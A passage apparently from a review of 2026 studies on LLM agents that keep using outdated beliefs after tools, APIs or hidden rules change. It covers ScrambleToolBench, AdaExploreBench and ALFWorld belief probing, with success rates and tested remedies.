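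Agents also copied details that didn't matter. When only the documentation described the calendar's fields, experienced agents wrote the start time in their earlier format in every run, while agents without experience used that format in 77% of runs.

Whether agents checked their results explains most of the remaining pattern. In runs where the tool definition showed the change or the meaning of a number changed, 184 agents used the old format and never looked up the result, and 183 of them failed. Another 97 used the old format but did look up the result, and 94 of them corrected the error. The model Qwen3.8-Flash checked every time and succeeded in all these runs, although its first call was usually wrong. Agents could therefore often overturn the old belief easily once they had looked. The main problem was a lack of new evidence, as with a bandit algorithm that rarely tries its other options.

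Agents also overlooked evidence they had been shown. Even when the tool definition listed the new field or value, they failed about half the time. In another test, the service returned the stored object after every call, so agents didn't have to ask for it. In 59 of the 77 remaining failures, the agent received an object showing the error and made no further attempt to correct it.

### Where a warning has to appear

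Xu and colleagues tested several remedies with agents whose experience was out of date:

| Remedy | Success, complete documentation | Success, incomplete documentation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 23% |
| Version number and notice of an update | 50% | not tested |
| Standing instruction to read the documentation first | 29% | not tested |
| The same instruction in the final request | 99% | 25% |
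| Instruction to check the stored result | 91% | 69% |
| Service returns the stored object | 79% | not tested |

Announcing the update had little effect. Similarly, when Gupta and colleagues stated the coin's bias, models without instruction tuning still gave heads a probability of about 60–80%, whatever the stated bias.

Agents followed the standing instruction, given at the start of the conversation, in 98% of runs for the first task but only 4% for the final one. This left the old documentation in the conversation, which may explain why the instruction did more harm than good. Placing the same instruction in the final request made every agent search, but searching helped only if the documentation contained the answer.

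Checking the result is more dependable because it doesn't require good documentation, but it raised model calls per task to 6.5 with complete documentation and 10.6 without it. An agent whose experience was still valid made about three.

The effect of a change also depended on how the agent kept its experience. On tasks that required information from the earlier task, a change lowered success by 53 percentage points when the earlier task was in the conversation, 27 points when the agent had written a note for itself, and 20 points when it received only the most relevant parts of that note. Agents with notes searched the documentation more often, although the experiments don't show why.

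### Tools that answer to new names

*ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) made changes easier to notice. Its agents had 28 tools with meaningless names and had to discover by trial what each one did. Each run had up to five tasks, with at most 100 actions per task. Between tasks, seven of the names moved to different tools without warning. Calling one of those names then ran the wrong tool, whose output looked different.

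A stale call is a call to a name that no longer runs the expected tool. Qwen 3.6 27B made the most, at 3.67 per task. Gemini 3.5 Flash made 0.93 per task and still completed all five tasks in 90% of runs. Other models had lower counts, down to zero, but they usually gave up early and so had fewer chances to make stale calls.

Some stale calls are also unavoidable, because calling the old name was often the only way to discover an unannounced change. Each task needed four tools, and on average one of them had moved. Repeated stale calls are better evidence that the agent isn't updating its belief. In one run, Qwen kept calling a name that had previously searched for files and now returned empty results. It attributed them to a wrong file name and tried variations. An empty result is weak evidence of a changed tool, because a working search tool also returns one when the file doesn't exist.

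The agents could have recovered in fewer actions by using information they already had. The seven names moved in a cycle, so when a name runs the wrong tool, the agent can next call that tool's old name. Repeating this step finds the missing tool after at most six extra calls. The method takes an average of about 4.25 extra actions per task, counting tasks where no needed tool has moved.

Gemini 3.1 Pro used 5.6 times as many extra actions as this method, and Claude Sonnet 5 used 7.5 times as many. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models because the method assumes a complete and current list of tools, and neither model had tried all 28 before the first change. But even when Gemini could have taken the next step in the cycle, it did so only 11.0% of the time, no more often than if it had chosen at random among the names it had encountered. It detected that the names were wrong but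 didn't identify where the tools had moved.

When names changed, raising the reasoning setting from lowest to highest increased Gemini 3.1 Pro's completion rate from 10% to 90% and Claude Sonnet 5's from 60% to 100%. Sonnet was no more likely to follow the cycle at the highest setting, so its improvement came from less wasteful searching.

A separate memory for tools and procedures raised completion by an average of 14 percentage points across four models. It reduced Qwen's stale calls from 3.67 to 2.05 per task but increased Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 2.38 to 2.76, possibly because the memory preserved outdated entries. Abdurahman, Ishii and colleagues (2026) warn in *Explicit Trait Inference for Multi-Agent Coordination* that keeping profiles of partners' usual behavior may similarly slow an agent's adaptation when a partner suddenly changes, though the profiles also keep the agent from overreacting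 to a single odd action.

Toh and colleagues changed the names before every new task, so the stable period was always one task long. Their counts show that agents revise inefficiently but can't show whether a longer stable period would lengthen the delay.

### Finding out what changed in a rule

Tool names are easy to test one at a time, but in *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026), agents had to discover a hidden rule that combined several factors. In one scenario, a production supervisor chose among four ways to reschedule an order. Each case had eight measurements, but only three mattered.

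Each episode had 12 batches of eight cases. Before each batch, the agent could test up to 16 cases of its own design and see how well each action would do. After the fifth, sixth or seventh batch, the rule changed without warning. One of the three factors stopped mattering, another took its place, and the effect of a third reversed.

Six of the eight models performed clearly better than chance before the change. Their scores fell by an average of 27 percentage points in the next batch, and in the last two batches they were still 7 to 19 points below their earlier level.

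Agents also reported which factors they thought mattered, and in which direction, just before the change and at the end. Across all models, they identified only the replacement in 17.7% of episodes, only the reversal in 4.1%, both in 6.8%, and neither in 71.5%.

Wang and colleagues conclude that agents find it harder to revise their beliefs about a known factor's effect than to notice that different factors matter. In one episode, for example, GPT-6 Sol ran two tests that differed only in the factor whose effect had reversed. The results showed the new direction, but the agent still reported the old one at the end.

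Many of the misses, though, occurred because the agent had never learned the old rule and so couldn't describe how it changed. Agents named exactly the right three factors in only 24% of their reports before the change. In 36% of episodes, they gave identical reports before and after the change, which is a more direct sign of failure to revise than the misses are.

Weak exploration is another possible explanation. Wang and colleagues tested it by varying the conditions for seven of the models. In the averages below, random choices score 0 and perfect choices score 100. The last column shows how well agents identified the change, also out of 100.

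| Condition | Score for choices | Different cases tested | Score for identifying the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 32.7 | 43 | 22.6 |
| Rule never changes | 38.0 | 31 | not applicable |
| Agent must test cases before every batch | 31.2 | 63 | 26.1 |
| Past batches stay visible | 43.0 | 37 | 20.7 |

Forcing agents to test more cases didn't improve their choices, so too little exploration doesn't fully explain why they chose poorly. Showing agents past batches, which are normally hidden, helped much more. Wang and colleagues infer that agents can learn from good evidence but choose uninformative tests. However, seeing past batches didn't help agents identify the change, so it may have improved their choices mainly by making each rule easier to learn.

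The stable period lasted 40, 48 or 56 cases, and Wang and colleagues don't compare recovery across the three lengths. About as many cases followed the change as preceded it, so even a learner whose delay was proportional to the stable period might have only begun to recover by the end. The incomplete recovery shows a failure to revise, but it is consistent with several possible relationships between the delay and the length of the stable period.

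### A wrong belief after a single action

An agent can also hold on to a belief it has only just formed. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Wang, Leong and colleagues, 2026) studied agents in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. In a typical failure, an agent sees a knife on a table and then leaves to look for one.

To measure the agent's belief, they interrupted it with a yes-or-no question about its surroundings and calculated the log-odds of "yes" from the model's logits. They corrected for any tendency of the model to answer "yes" or "no" when asked the same question without a history.

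The researchers selected 100 cases in which an agent had ignored an observation and measured its belief at three points. Before the agent acted, its log-odds were near zero. After it acted but before it saw the result, it had a strong but incorrect belief about what had happened. The observation moved this belief only slightly toward the truth, and the log-odds stayed on the wrong side of zero. When the researchers added a correct description of the surroundings to the prompt, the belief became correct and the agent succeeded more often.

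The researchers chose cases where agents had ignored an observation, so the results don't measure how often observations fail to correct a belief. But a belief can resist correction without resting on much evidence, since a single action was enough to create this one. The experiment demonstrates a failure to revise, but it doesn't test the proportional law, because no rule changed and no long stable period came first.

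The proposed remedy has the agent state what it expects from an action, compare this with what it observes, and then write an updated description of its surroundings. Across three simulated environments, this method raised success rates by about 3 percentage points on average for a model that was only instructed to use it. Smaller models trained to use it gained more than 10 points.

On ALFWorld, the method succeeded in 49.8% of tasks, compared with 46.3% for an agent that reflected several times and used slightly more text, so longer reasoning alone doesn't explain the gain. But the method also replaces a long record of past actions with a short summary, which may account for part of the improvement. Since the rules in these environments never changed, it is uncertain how much the method would shorten the delay after a real change.
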